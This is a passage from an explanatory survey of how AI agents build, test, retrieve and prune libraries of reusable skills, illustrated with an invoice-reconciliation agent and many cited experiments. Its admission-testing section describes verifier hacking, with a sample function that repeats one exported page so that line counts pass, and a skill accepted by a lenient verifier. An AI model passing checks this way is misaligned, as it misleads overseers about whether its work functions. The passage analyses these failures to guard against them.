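Because these are held-out tasks, the result is better evidence for reuse than scores on tasks used during optimisation. But the training trajectories came from a stronger model than the one tested, so some of the gain is probably the stronger model's know-how in written form. The loop also used far more computation than the single pass, while the agent without skills got no extra computation. However, the single pass and the full loop started from the same trajectories, so better trajectories can't explain the gap between them. Removing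 the task tests did the least damage, so a wholesaler with no automatic test for a finished invoice might get much of the benefit from the other two checks.

### Learning from failures as well

MIND-Skill needs a successful trajectory for every skill. Failed trajectories also contain information, but they seldom show what caused the failure. If the invoice agent wrongly sends the 130-line invoice to the clerk, it may have misread a total, overlooked the other pages or compared the wrong columns, and each mistake calls for a different lesson.

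Trace2Skill, which Li and colleagues ran for comparison, treats successes and failures separately. The agent first attempts all the training tasks. One model reads each successful trajectory in a single call. For each failure, another model can run code, test a repair and reset the environment, for up to forty steps. A merging stage then combines all the lessons into one skill directory, which the agent receives in full with every task. With Qwen writing the skills, Trace2Skill reached 67.3% on AppWorld's normal tasks and 46.8% on the challenge tasks. The comparison with MIND-Skill isn't quite fair, because Trace2Skill learned from Qwen's own attempts and MIND-Skill learned from a stronger model's.

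*Reflect After Failure* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) explains more fully how a system can use failures. Its agent, HiMeco, moves through simulated rooms and answers spatial questions, such as which of two objects is closer to a third. In the first round it attempts each question once with an empty library. In the second and third rounds it attempts each question three times: once with written strategies from the library, once with strategies and a trial skill, and once with neither. After each attempt, a diagnostic module gives separate scores for signs of failure in perception, exploration and planning. The library changes only between rounds, so all attempts within a round use the same version, and the fourth round is the test.

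HiMeco then compares the attempts at each question and draws new strategies from three sources. If any attempt succeeded, the best one supplies a strategy, with the answer and coordinates removed. If several attempts all failed with the same answer, fixed rules produce a correction, such as looking from another position. A language model also compares the attempts and proposes lessons. For most tasks, HiMeco treats a correct attempt as an example to follow only if its recorded evidence passes a consistency check, which keeps out some lucky guesses. The invoice agent would need a similar check, because it can send an invoice to the clerk for a bad reason and still be right.

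With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as the model, accuracy rose from 56.9% in the first round to 69.2% in the last. Each round used the same 208 questions, so the figures measure improvement with practice on those questions. The only evidence of transfer to new questions is three worked examples. The evidence for diagnosis is a little more direct. When Li and colleagues withheld the scores and failure labels from the reflecting model, accuracy fell on all four tasks, by 3.7 to 20 points. The tasks had only 20 to 27 questions each, so the largest drop amounts to four questions. The module could also consult the simulator's hidden records after each attempt, for example to see where the agent should have stood. The wholesaler has no records as good as these, though the clerk's notes on returned invoices might serve.

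### How specific an entry should be

A model that writes an entry has to decide what to leave out. MIND-Skill's instructions sort the possible statements into three classes. It keeps conventions that hold across tasks but are hard to guess without having done the work. It drops whatever the task description already implies, and it drops answers leaked from the original case. The invoice trajectory contains all three:

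| Class | Statement drawn from the 130-line invoice | In the entry? |
|---|---|---|
| Convention worth keeping | An export may be incomplete. Continue until the number of lines matches the count at the top of the invoice. | Yes |
| Implied by the task | Compare the invoice with the purchase order. | No |
| Leaked answer | Export three pages, then mark the invoice as matched. | No |

The induction agent's starting prompt includes the rule that a skill is too specific if a reader could guess the original task from the skill alone.

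The fifty-row limit is hard to place in this scheme. Nobody could know it without the trajectory, and MIND-Skill names hard-coded thresholds as an example of leakage. Yet the limit holds for every invoice in that portal, and a model cannot supply such a fact from its training. The judge's prompt is stricter still, describing the acceptable conventions as general software patterns that a programmer can assume anyway. It also tells the judge to score a skill higher the more of it a developer could have written from the task description alone. Taken literally, this rewards entries that contain little new information. It did no visible harm on AppWorld, where removing the review lowered the scores, but there the agent can look up function names and fields in the documentation. The wholesaler's portal may have no documentation that mentions the limit.

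The right class for a fact depends on the tasks the entry is meant to serve. The number fifty is a leaked detail in an entry about reconciling documents in general, but in an entry about this one portal it is a convention, which the operator may change. The instruction to check the line count is safe to include in either entry.

The right level may also depend on the model that reads the entry. Li and colleagues compared two skills written for Qwen from the same training task, one by Qwen itself and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Both described essentially the same procedure, but GPT-5.4's version used more technical labels and added finer checks. On the test tasks for which Qwen's skill was retrieved, twelve more changed from fail to pass than from pass to fail. For GPT-5.4's skill, the difference was one. This is a single pair, and over the whole experiment the two models' skills had almost the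 same average scores (59.1 and 58.9).

### How many cases to wait for

Nobody can tell from a single trajectory which details are accidental. If an agent processes a three-page invoice from a supplier's portal that exports fifty rows at a time, both numbers look like fixed facts about the job. A second invoice from the same portal, with 210 lines, shows that the number of pages varies while the export limit stays at fifty rows. A long invoice from another supplier's portal shows whether the limit is general.

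Systems differ in how much repetition they require. MIND-Skill writes a skill from one trajectory and relies on its checks to remove details incidental to that trajectory. With the numbers above, the compression formula requires two uses. HiMeco's main method for turning code into skills requires a pattern to occur in at least two episodes, with success in at least 60% of them. It counts each episode once per update, however many attempts contain the pattern, so three attempts at one invoice would count as one episode.

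Under the 60% rule, a pattern seen in two episodes must succeed in both, one seen in three must succeed in at least two, and one seen in five must succeed in at least three. This is a low bar, because HiMeco's agent answered 57% of the questions correctly before it had a library. At that rate, a pattern that contributes nothing would meet the two-episode requirement about a third of the time ($0.57^2 \approx 0.32$), if the episodes are independent. New skills in HiMeco therefore start on trial and must succeed in actual use. Repeated failures can also produce trial routines without meeting the threshold.

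If the agent waits to write an entry, it has to solve the export problem again each time. For the wholesaler, it makes sense to write a candidate entry after the first long invoice but limit it to that portal. The agent can widen the entry once the same problem has occurred on another portal. One case justifies a narrow entry if the mistake is serious, but waiting for three or four cases does no harm when the entry would only save a few clicks.

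### Layered libraries

A library can also hold the same knowledge at several levels. DreamCoder's library does this automatically because new functions call older ones. Its sorting program, for example, uses "take the *n*th largest number", which sits four layers deep. *SKILLPYRAMID* (Xiong, Miao and colleagues, 2026) builds such layers out of written skills, using language models in place of a formula.

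One model reads the names and descriptions of all skills and groups those that seem related, then reads the full text within each group. A second model builds the connections. Suppose the wholesaler has separate skills for reconciling invoices, credit notes and delivery notes. All three page through a list, so the second model moves that operation into an "atomic" skill one layer below and rewrites the three to refer to it. They also share an outline, which becomes an abstract skill one layer above: fetch the document, fetch the company's own record, compare the two, and pass large differences to a person. When no skill covers a task, such as checking a carrier's freight bill, the system writes a new skill using the outline from the upper layer and the operations from the lower one. It keeps the new skill only if the task succeeds.

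Xiong and colleagues tested this in text-based versions of household chores, online shopping and school science experiments, with four models from 2025. SkillPyramid's average score was 73.7, compared with 65.8 for the same starting skills in a flat library and 53.4 with no skills. On unseen tasks, it scored 84.8 and the flat library scored 73.9. The gain in online shopping was small, and for two of the four models, a method based only on reflecting on past attempts did better there. Besides layering its skills, SkillPyramid composes new ones for tasks that the existing ones don't cover, so some of the eleven-point gain on unseen tasks may come from having a skill written for the task.

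### Signs that the level is wrong

An over-specific entry tends to work on near copies of its original case and to go unused or mislead the agent on other tasks. Li and colleagues give an example from ACE, a system that adds lessons to a single long playbook. The original task was to refund a friend after an accidental payment request. The entry gives a five-step recipe with named functions, a filter and a sort order, under a heading that nearly repeats the task. ACE puts the whole playbook into every prompt, so the agent reads this recipe for every task. The harm may be limited, since ACE scored 51.1% on AppWorld's challenge tasks and MIND-Skill scored 51.8%.

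A narrow rule worded as a general one is more dangerous. An example is the rule to leave unmentioned fields empty, which failed on the court form. A wholesaler can catch such rules by comparing results with and without the entry separately for each portal or supplier.

An over-general entry is harder to notice because it rarely causes an error that anyone can trace to it. Agents open it often and then do what they would have done anyway. "Make sure the data is complete before comparing" is true, but an agent that reads it may still trust the export button to export everything. The pass rate hardly changes, and the number of steps doesn't fall, because the agent has to work out the details each time.

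*SkillComposer* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) built libraries by merging similar skills into broader ones. On a set of programming problems, the merged library lowered a small model's pass rate from 56.6% to 54.7%, and a larger model's from 79.7% to 78.0%. When the system instead wrote a skill for the problem at hand and refined it over repeated attempts, the rates rose to 59.1% and 83.1%. Merging may have removed useful detail. But the merged skills came from a different collection of problems, so they may have fitted these ones badly, and the repeated attempts used extra computation. MemP, an existing method that extracts procedures from successful trajectories, did worse than the merged library, at 47.4% and 66.3%.

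The same kind of entry can raise one model's success rate and lower another's. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explore, Execute, Evolve*, gave agents controlling a simulated robot arm one skill learned on a different task. The skills combined advice, code and notes on failed attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on the first try rose from 30% to 44%, while Anthropic's Opus 5 fell from 60% to 56%. Both agents finished sooner, and Opus 5 cut its average time from 77 minutes to 43.5, a benefit that an evaluation of first-try success alone would miss.

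## Testing an entry before it is stored

Distillation produces candidate entries that read well, but this is weak evidence that they work. The table lists the tests available for checking an entry before it is stored, roughly from weakest to strongest. Formal proof is last because it gives the most certainty, though only about the exact statement proved.

| Test | What a pass establishes | What can still be wrong |
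|---|---|---|
| A language model reads the entry | It looks sensible | The portal may behave differently |
| One successful run | It can work | The agent might have succeeded anyway |
| Unit tests | The code is right on chosen inputs | Other inputs, and agents that call it wrongly |
| Preconditions and postconditions | A run met every stated condition | Conditions nobody stated |
| Replay on past cases | It copes with known work | New suppliers and portals |
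| Held-out tasks | The agent does well on new work | It may do as well without the entry |
| Runs with and without the entry | The entry makes a difference | Kinds of task outside the test |
| Formal proof | A stated property always holds | Whether any task needs it |

### Opinions, single runs and unit tests

SkillWeaver, the web agent from Zheng and colleagues, uses the three tests that take the least effort, in sequence. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, proposes a practice task on a website and attempts it. A language model reviews the task, the actions, the screenshots and the resulting changes to the site, and judges whether the attempt succeeded. If it did, a model turns the trajectory into a Python function. Software checks the code for common mistakes, and the harness then runs it, with model-generated inputs if the function needs any.

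Running code exposes errors that a reader would miss. One of SkillWeaver's functions identifies pills on a medical website, and an early version failed because its instruction to click "Search" matched several buttons. The model corrected the instruction and recorded the problem in the function's documentation. Test runs with made-up inputs are less useful for checking results, because there is no known correct answer to compare against. They show that the function finishes, but a model has to judge whether its output is correct.

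The wholesaler has a better way to test `export_all_lines`, which exports a long invoice page by page. It has old invoices with 30, 50, 51 and 130 lines, and the clerk's records show what each export should contain. These four tests would still miss some faults. For example, if an invoice's line count includes a cancelled line that the portal doesn't export, the function will keep requesting pages forever.

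Unit tests also can't show whether an agent will call a function correctly. SkillWeaver's agent, looking for nut-free chocolate chip cookies on a recipe site, chose a suitable search function but entered "chocolate chip, -nuts" and got no results.

A single successful run of the whole agent covers this step, but success may be luck. Suppose the agent handles 40% of difficult invoices without help. An entry that changes nothing will then pass a one-run test 40% of the time. If the system may submit five versions, the chance that at least one of them passes is

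$$1 - 0.6^5 \approx 0.92$$

Test runs can also have real consequences. Zheng and colleagues checked every action by hand before their agent carried it out on live websites. For the wholesaler, a test that marks an invoice as matched could release a payment, so the test should run on a copy of the portal or use a read-only account.

### Preconditions and postconditions

A precondition is something that must hold before an entry runs, and a postcondition is something that must hold afterwards. Software can check both on every run:

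```python
def export_checked(portal, invoice_id):
    assert portal.is_open(invoice_id)                    # before
    lines = export_all_lines(portal, invoice_id)
    assert len(lines) == portal.line_count(invoice_id)   # after
    assert len({line.number for line in lines}) == len(lines)
    return lines
```

Each `assert` stops the program if its condition is false. The last one checks that no line number appears twice. Without that check, if the portal ignored the page number and returned the first fifty rows of a 100-line invoice twice, the count would be right but half the invoice would be missing.

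Jiang and colleagues define a skill to include a condition for when it applies, which serves as a precondition. Their definition also includes a termination condition, but this is weaker than a postcondition. It holds when the skill has finished, whether or not it succeeded, so someone still has to write down what counts as success.

ContractSkill, a system for web tasks, bases its admission test on such conditions. According to Li, it rewrites a loosely worded skill as a contract that software can check. A failed check shows which part of the skill is faulty, and the system repairs only that part. This works best for conditions that a program can evaluate, such as "exported all lines". A condition like "noticed anything unusual about the supplier" would need a judge.

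### Past cases, new cases and a comparison

The wholesaler also has a year of invoices with the clerk's decisions. Having the agent process fifty of them with the new entry tests the whole job, including whether the agent understands the entry. A written lesson has no code to test, so this is its first real check beyond a reader's opinion. The test must leave out the invoice that prompted the entry, because the entry will almost certainly work there. Past invoices also come mostly from familiar suppliers, so the test may miss problems with new ones.

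Held-out tasks address the first problem systematically, and the second if they include unfamiliar suppliers. SkillOpt, as Li describes it, makes small additions, deletions and replacements in a skill document and keeps an edit only if the score on held-out tasks improves. EvoSkill uses correct answers to diagnose failures and selects among versions by their held-out performance. Li reports gains of 7.3 and 12.1 percentage points for EvoSkill on two question-answering benchmarks. But tasks used to choose between dozens of versions no longer count as held out, so the final score has to be measured on a separate set.

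Held-out scores still need a baseline. When deciding whether to admit a skill, SkillGen runs the agent with and without it, counts the failures the skill fixed, and subtracts the successes it turned into failures.

### What a proof leaves open

A formal proof can establish more than any number of test runs because it covers every case within its assumptions. For example, one could prove that if `export_all_lines` finishes, it returns at least as many lines as the portal's count. The proof would hold for invoices of any length, but it would not show that the lines are the right ones or that the function finishes.

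Mathematical libraries show most clearly that an entry can be true without being useful. A proof checker kept false lemmas out of LEGO-Prover's library, but Berlot-Attwell and colleagues found no lemma repeated word for word across proofs. A library of proved lemmas still needs a test of whether those lemmas help with new problems.

### What happens without the test

*CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most cited evidence for admission tests. In its system, one model session, the generator, writes a skill for a SkillsBench task and uses it to produce an output. A separate session, the verifier, writes tests based on the task's instructions, its input files and that output. When a test fails, the verifier reports the probable cause and the generator revises the skill. When all the verifier's tests pass, the system runs the skill again in a fresh environment and applies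 the benchmark's hidden tests. The generator receives only a pass or fail result from these. If the skill fails, the verifier makes its own tests stricter and the cycle repeats, for up to five rounds of hidden tests.

With Claude Opus 4.6, the resulting skills reached a pass rate of 71.1% on 85 tasks, compared with 30.6% without a skill. Without the verifier, the rate was 41.1%. Li cites this drop as evidence that controlling admission to the library matters, but both versions kept the hidden tests. Removing the verifier deprived the generator of explanations for its failures, so the experiment mainly shows that detailed feedback helps when writing a skill. It doesn't show what would happen if untested skills entered a library.

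The generator also received background documents about the task's subject. An agent that only read these documents before attempting the tasks passed 42.4% of them. Revising a skill up to five times using only pass-or-fail answers therefore did no better than reading the documents. The two pass rates each come from a single run of the benchmark and differ by one task. All the skills were also tested on the tasks they were written for, so none of the figures measures transfer to new work.

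The same experiment suggests that a single pass is weak evidence that a skill works reliably. For 75 of the 85 tasks (88%), Zhang and colleagues' system found a skill that passed the hidden tests during the writing stage. The average pass rate over five later runs was 71.1%. Some of that 17-point drop is probably due to skills that passed once by luck.

Li also reports that SkillWeaver fell below its no-library baseline on its hardest web tasks when it skipped practice and verification. This claim is best treated as unconfirmed, because the main results from Zheng and colleagues include no run without practice or testing. Those results compare the agent with and without its finished skills, which raised its success rate from 22.6% to 29.8% on WebArena, a set of simulated websites.

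*Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence about skills written without access to the tests used to score them. Five generators turned code repositories and long documents into skills, and the same agent, running on the model MiniMax-2.5, used all of them. On average over six generating models, the agent did slightly worse with skills from four of the five generators than with no skill, on both code and document tasks. Zhou and colleagues kept only tasks that an agent could pass with a reference skill refined on test feedback, so the poor results weren't due to impossible tasks.

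EvoSkill was one of the four generators, and its skills scored 10.8% on code tasks, compared with 13.8% for no skill, and 23.2% on document tasks, compared with 23.4%. The generators saw no reference outputs, so EvoSkill may have lacked the answers it normally uses to select versions. These differences are too small to show that the skills do harm, but they don't support storing generated skills without testing them.

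### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose the agent passes 50% of tasks without an entry and 60% with it. The wholesaler wants an experiment that would detect this difference 80% of the time, and that would report a difference for a useless entry only 5% of the time. If every run is independent, each arm (with the entry and without it) needs about

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.4}{0.1^2} \approx 384$$

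runs. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so 390 is a reasonable round figure. At roughly 400,000 tokens per run, the two arms together would use about 300 million tokens to test one entry. Detecting a gain of five points instead of ten would take about four times as many runs.

Much of this cost comes from differences between tasks. Some invoices are easy and some are nearly impossible, and with independent samples one arm may happen to get more of the easy ones. Running both arms on the same tasks removes this source of noise. If $d$ is the share of tasks on which the two runs have different outcomes, the number of tasks needed is about

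$$n \approx 7.84 \times \frac{d}{0.1^2}$$

All the rows below describe the same ten-point gain:

| Tasks that pass only with the entry | Tasks that pass only without it | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 392 |
| 20% | 10% | 235 |
| 15% | 5% | 157 |
| 11% | 1% | 94 |

The first row shows the case where the two runs are independent, and pairing saves nothing. In the third row, pairing takes 314 runs (two for each of 157 tasks) instead of about 780. The saving depends on how consistent the agent is. Most of the changes between runs will come from the entry if the agent reliably passes half its tasks and reliably fails the rest, but many will be noise if it has an even chance of passing each task.

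*SkillJuror* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison of this kind. It arranged the skills for 82 SkillsBench tasks in two ways, as one long file and as a short file with links to others, keeping the knowledge the same. Every trial used the same rebuilt starting files and the same checking script, so only the layout differed. With the linked version, agents opened 3.85 parts of the skill per attempt instead of 1.18, and they passed 17 more of 410 trials, a gain of 4.1 percentage points. If the pass rates were near 50% and all the trials were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in four. Testing both layouts on the same tasks may make the evidence somewhat stronger than that, but five attempts at each of 82 tasks give less evidence about other tasks than 410 different tasks would.

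Large effects take far fewer runs to detect, provided the test uses tasks the entry applies to. Suppose only 5% of invoices are long, and the export lesson raises the pass rate on those from 20% to 80%. The gain across all invoices is three points, which could take more than 4,000 runs per arm to detect. On long invoices alone, a dozen or so runs per arm would probably be enough. A separate sample of ordinary invoices can then show whether the lesson hurts performance elsewhere.

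When even a dozen runs are too many, a library can admit an entry on trial and keep counting, as HiMeco does with its code skills. For each skill, Li and colleagues record how often the agent called it, how often it ran properly, how often the evidence it gathered passed the required checks, and how often the answer was then correct. To avoid overrating a skill after one or two successes, they adjust each rate with

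$$\rho(a,b) = \frac{a + \lambda\mu}{b + \lambda}$$

where $a$ is the number of successes in $b$ uses, $\mu$ is the rate they would assume without any data, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight that assumption gets. With $\mu = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 4$, for example, two successes in two uses give 0.67, and 18 in 20 give 0.83. The skill with the longer record ranks higher, although it has failed twice. HiMeco can suspend a skill that proves unreliable.

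### Testing many candidates

A library that grows by itself tests many candidates, and each test is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose the agent proposes 20 entries that all do nothing, and tests each of them at a one-sided 5% level, so that a useless entry passes one time in twenty. The chance that at least one gets in is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

In practice, some candidates will be good, but perhaps not many. Li cites a benchmark of 49 publicly available software-engineering skills, of which seven improved results, 39 made no improvement and three made results worse. With the same 5% level and 80% power, a test would on average admit 5.6 of the seven helpful skills and about two of the 39 useless ones, so roughly a quarter of the new entries would be useless.

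Lowering the threshold to 0.25% would reduce the chance of admitting any of 20 useless entries to about 5%, but would require roughly twice as many runs per entry. Retesting only the entries that passed the first test, on fresh tasks, has the same effect on false admissions. It adds few runs because, on average, only one of the 20 useless entries would reach the second test. However, a good entry with an 80% chance of passing each test has only a 64% chance of passing both.

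Revised versions count as candidates too. A system that rewrites an entry after every failure and resubmits it gets the same extra chances to pass as a system that proposes several different entries. The passing score will tend to be too high, because the system stops as soon as an entry passes.

### Passing because the test is flawed

Comparing line counts with the clerk's records looks like a reasonable test for `export_all_lines`. The following version passes it on every invoice:

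```python
def export_all_lines(portal, invoice_id):
    n = portal.line_count(invoice_id)
    return (portal.export(invoice_id, 1) * n)[:n]
```

The entry exports the first page, repeats it many times and cuts the result to the right length. Such an entry can arise without any intent to cheat. It may well end up in the library if the system keeps whatever passes the test and a correct version is harder to find.

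Li's survey lists "verifier hacking" among the typical failures at the admission stage. It is unclear how often this happens in libraries that agents build for themselves. Zhang and colleagues document a related problem in detail, in which a skill passed because the test was too lenient. The task was to find a planet's orbital period, to five decimal places, from measurements of its star's brightness. The skill passed all 15 of the verifier's tests but only three of the four hidden tests. The verifier had accepted any period within 1% of its own estimate.

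Stricter tests then caused the opposite error. In a later round, the verifier used a fairly crude method to calculate a period of 3.24158 days and rejected the skill's more accurate answer of 3.24156. The final version passed the hidden tests, and fresh agents using it succeeded in all five trials. Without the hidden tests, the system would have stored the imprecise skill.

Hiding the tests from the model that writes the entries makes it harder for the model to exploit them deliberately. CoEvoSkills does this by returning only pass or fail, but repeated results still let the system select versions that happen to suit the test. Checking properties that the original test ignored also helps. In the invoice example, the rule against repeated line numbers would catch the false export as soon as an invoice had more than fifty lines. An attacker could deliberately exploit the same gaps in the tests,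 so a person should read any code that can move money, even if it passes.

### Why the author should not be the only judge

Suppose a model misreads the wholesaler's "above €5" rule as "€5 or more" and writes an entry based on that reading. If it also writes the test, the test will probably require a difference of exactly €5 to go to the clerk. The entry would then pass, even though both it and the test are wrong. More tests from the same session would add little, because they would be based on the same misreading.

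CoEvoSkills tries to avoid this by running the verifier in a fresh session. The verifier gets only the task, the inputs, the output and its own earlier tests, not the skill or the generator's reasoning. Zhang and colleagues also tried Anthropic's skill for writing skills, adapted to run without a person. One session drafted a skill, tested it and refined it at least three times, and another session used the result. The pass rate was 34.1%, barely above the 30.6% for no skill. This is consistent with the case for a separate verifier, but it doesn't isolate the verifier's effect, because this method also lacked the hidden tests' verdicts.

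A fresh session is only partly independent. In CoEvoSkills the generator and the verifier ran on the same model, so both may make the same mistakes. The clerk's past decisions are better evidence, because they come from someone who applied the company's rules. If there are no such records, a different model can write the tests, and a person can check a few cases near a boundary, such as €4.99, €5.00 and €5.01.

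### Entries that pass alone and fail together

Testing entries separately can miss errors that appear only when the agent uses them together. Suppose one entry's instructions are to export credits as negative amounts and add up all the lines, and another's are to add up the charges and subtract the credits. Each gives the right total by itself, so both would pass separate admission tests. If the agent follows both, it subtracts a negative number, so the credit raises the total instead of lowering it.

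Testing every combination soon becomes impossible, since a library of 100 entries contains 4,950 pairs. A practical alternative is to compare the current library's performance with and without each candidate entry. HiMeco tests its trial skills this way, alongside its written strategies. EvoSkill's selection also seems to help. Li reports that it avoided the redundant and conflicting skills that accumulated when the system accepted improvements greedily.

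Software can detect some conflicts between entries before running them if each entry has a contract, a description of what must be true beforehand and what the entry changes. Jiang and colleagues note that older planning programs described actions this way. If the first credit entry is specified to produce negative amounts and the second requires positive ones, software can find the conflict by comparing the two contracts.

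Some conflicts will appear only in use, so it is worth comparing the whole library with an earlier version after every ten or so admissions. If the newer version does worse, the wholesaler can remove half of the new entries and repeat the comparison, then keep halving the group that could contain the cause. If one of ten new entries is responsible, finding it takes about four such comparisons. If two entries cause the problem only in combination, splitting the batch may separate them, and each half will then pass.

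## Retrieving entries and pruning the library

A tested entry is useful only if the agent opens it for the right job. Suppose the wholesaler's library holds 120 entries after a year, and a dozen of them explain how to compare lists of amounts, such as invoices, credit notes, delivery notes and freight bills. The agent chooses between them by reading each entry's name and short description. The wholesaler can make that choice easier by improving the search or removing entries. There is decent evidence that choosing gets harder when a library contains many similar entries. The evidence that pruning helps is weaker, and the study that argues for it most directly did not test a library that could grow without limit.

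A wrong choice can leave the agent worse off than having no library. Say it completes 50% of difficult jobs unaided, 70% with the right entry and 40% with a wrong one. If it picks the right entry with probability $a$, its pass rate is

$$0.7a + 0.4(1-a)$$

which is 67% for $a = 0.9$ and 46% for $a = 0.2$. The library starts to do harm once $a$ falls below one third.

### Choosing from a longer list

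In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, Xiaoxiao Li (2026) asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to choose the right skill for each request from artificial libraries of 5 to 200 skills. The skills covered eight fields, including mathematics, coding and translation, and each request had one correct answer. With up to 20 skills, both models chose correctly more than 90% of the time. Accuracy fell steadily beyond 30 skills and reached about 20% at 200.

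Xiaoxiao Li fitted a curve to these results,

$$\text{accuracy} \approx \frac{\alpha}{1 + (N/\kappa)^{\gamma}}$$

where $N$ is the number of skills, $\alpha$ is the accuracy in a small library, $\kappa$ is the size at which half of that accuracy has gone, and $\gamma$ sets how steep the fall is. The fitted $\kappa$ was about 92 for GPT-4o-mini and 84 for GPT-4o. The paper describes the pattern as a phase transition, with stable accuracy up to a critical size and a sharp drop after it. The fitted curve looks smoother than that. For GPT-4o-mini it gives roughly 90% at 20 skills, 70% at 50 and 45% at 100, so there is no safe size just below a cliff.

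The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills*, by a different Li, attributes a slower decline to this work, from 96 to 98% at 16 to 32 skills down to 92% at 64, 78% at 128 and 64% at 256. The January 2026 version of the paper reports a faster decline at different library sizes, and its pool of 200 skills is too small for a library of 256. The survey's figures may come from a later version that used other models. Until someone traces their source, they are a poor basis for deciding how large a library can get.

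Similarity between entries affects retrieval more than the size of the library does. In a second experiment, Xiaoxiao Li gave each skill one or two rivals with a similar description but a different function. A skill for adding numbers, for example, got a rival that computed their average. With 20 distinct skills, the models chose correctly every time. With ten skills and ten rivals, also 20 in total, accuracy fell by 18 to 30 points. With ten skills and twenty rivals, GPT-4o was right 70% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 37%. The wholesaler's dozen comparison entries would therefore cause more trouble than a hundred unrelated ones, and the easiest fix is to rewrite their descriptions to state what is unique to each. For example, "Compares documents", which fits all twelve, could be replaced in one entry with "Checks a credit note, whose amounts reduce what we owe".

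Both models date from 2024, and in these tests they only had to name a skill from a list. *Skill-Use* (2026) reports a test in a working agent harness, with the right skill installed alongside 0, 9, 19 or 29 others picked at random. Performance dropped visibly between one skill and ten, especially for weaker models, and changed little after that. With the larger libraries, most failures were runs in which the agent opened no skill. It seldom opened the wrong one, perhaps because randomly picked skills rarely resemble the right one.

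### Hierarchies, graphs and a second reading

In a hierarchy, the agent first picks a group, such as "comparing documents", and then an entry within it. Xiaoxiao Li tried this on libraries of up to 120 skills in groups of three. With 60 or more skills, the hierarchy raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from about 45% to about 84%, and GPT-4o's from about 63% to 72%. The skills within a group were near-synonyms, such as "Calculate Sum" and "Compute Total", and only one counted as correct, so the test probably scored some harmless choices as errors. A hierarchy also adds a way to fail, because an agent in the wrong group cannot find the right entry unless it can go back. If each of two steps goes right 90% of the time, both go right 81% of the time.

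A dependency graph helps an agent find entries that a task needs but that do not resemble it. A request to reconcile an invoice matches the description of the reconciliation skill, but it may not match `export_all_lines`, which that skill needs. If the library records the link between them, the search can fetch both. The Graph of Skills method works this way. *CaSKG* (2026) presents a variant that assesses candidate links before relying on them, and compares the two methods on simulated household chores, using libraries of 200 to 2,000 skills. With the model MiniMax-M2.7, the variant's success rate was 7 to 23 percentage points higher. Success did not fall steadily as the library grew in these tests. MiniMax did best with 1,000 skills, and a Qwen model did best with 500.

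In reranking, a fast search over the descriptions finds, say, the twenty closest entries, and a slower model then reads the full text of each and puts them in order. The full text can include details missing from the description, such as whether an entry covers invoices in foreign currencies. *Beyond Gain* (2026) uses this kind of two-stage search to look for a task's own skill among 10,000 others, and counts the skill as found if it ranks in the top three. Xiaoxiao Li found no benefit from showing the models full instructions along with descriptions, but the instructions in that experiment were templates. "Execute the calculation and return the result" fits any skill in mathematics, so reading it could not have helped the models choose between them.

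Software can also leave out entries that cannot apply. If an entry requires an open invoice and there is none, the harness can drop it from the list before passing the list to any model. The system Skill-V also filters entries by applicability.

### Letting the agent decline every entry

A search that always returns its best match will give the agent an entry even when nothing in the library fits the job. The remedy is to allow "none" as an answer. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Library Drift*, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on programming problems. A search drew up a shortlist, and a language model then picked one skill or none. It picked a skill for 73% of the held-out tasks, and the pass rate rose by 32.8 percentage points over a run. When the researchers removed that model and inserted the top search result directly, 98% of the tasks got a skill and the gain shrank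 to 7.7 points. This change removed both the option to decline and the choice among the shortlisted skills, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

The runs in *Skill-Use* show that an agent can also decline to open entries too readily. The wholesaler needs to watch for both errors. It can count how often the agent opened nothing on jobs that a suitable entry covers, and how often it opened something on jobs that no entry covers. Combining the two counts would hide poor search when the agent is cautious.

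### The Library Drift experiment

Zhang and colleagues focus mainly on pruning. They think that when entries pile up unchecked, search gets worse, the agent receives stale or harmful advice, and the pass rate falls below the no-library baseline without any error message. They call this "library drift". Their remedy is Ratchet, a system in which one frozen model writes, selects and retires its own skills.

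The tasks came from MBPP+, a set of 378 short Python exercises. The researchers dropped about 273 that Opus 4.7 solved in all five trial runs, drew 100 from the rest, and kept 40 of those as held-out tasks. The model wrote one answer per exercise and could not run its code. In each of 100 rounds, Ratchet did the following:

1. It attempted the held-out tasks and then the 60 training tasks, with one skill or none for each.
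2. A critic, another call to the model, read the failures. It judged whether the skill had helped, hurt, made no difference or not applied, and named the pattern behind the failure.
3. When at least three failures shared a pattern, a writer turned them into a skill, up to two per round, following a written guide on how skills should look.
4. A curator retired poor skills. If a new skill would take the library past 50, it removed the lowest-scoring one.

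The curator scored each skill $s$ by

$$\hat{c}(s) = \frac{\text{successes} - \text{failures}}{\text{trials}}$$

counting only attempts in which the model had the skill in front of it. It retired a skill after at least 100 trials if the score was −0.10 or lower.

The held-out pass rate rose from 0.258 at the start to an average of 0.584 over the last ten rounds, or from about 10 of the 40 tasks to about 23. The paper also reports a peak of 0.658, but a maximum over 100 rounds makes any system look better than it usually performs. Even the version that never showed the model a skill started at 0.283 and peaked at 0.375.

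Eight further set-ups each changed one part of the system, with three runs per set-up. The gain is the average pass rate over the last ten rounds minus the average over the first ten.

| Change to the standard set-up | Gain | Held-out tasks given a skill | Skills at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.328 | 73% | 50 |
| Never show a skill to the model | +0.002 | 0% | 42 |
| Insert the top search result directly | +0.077 | 98% | 42 |
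| Write skills without the guide | +0.187 | 80% | 50 |
| Retire after 20 trials, at a score of 0 or lower | −0.019 | 19% | 2 |
| Do not combine similar failure patterns | +0.374 | 80% | 50 |
| Do not skip patterns that a skill already covers | +0.363 | 70% | 50 |
| Raise the cap to 100 | +0.317 | 75% | 100 |
| Rewrite the guide every ten rounds | +0.372 | 74% | 50 |

### What the eight changes support

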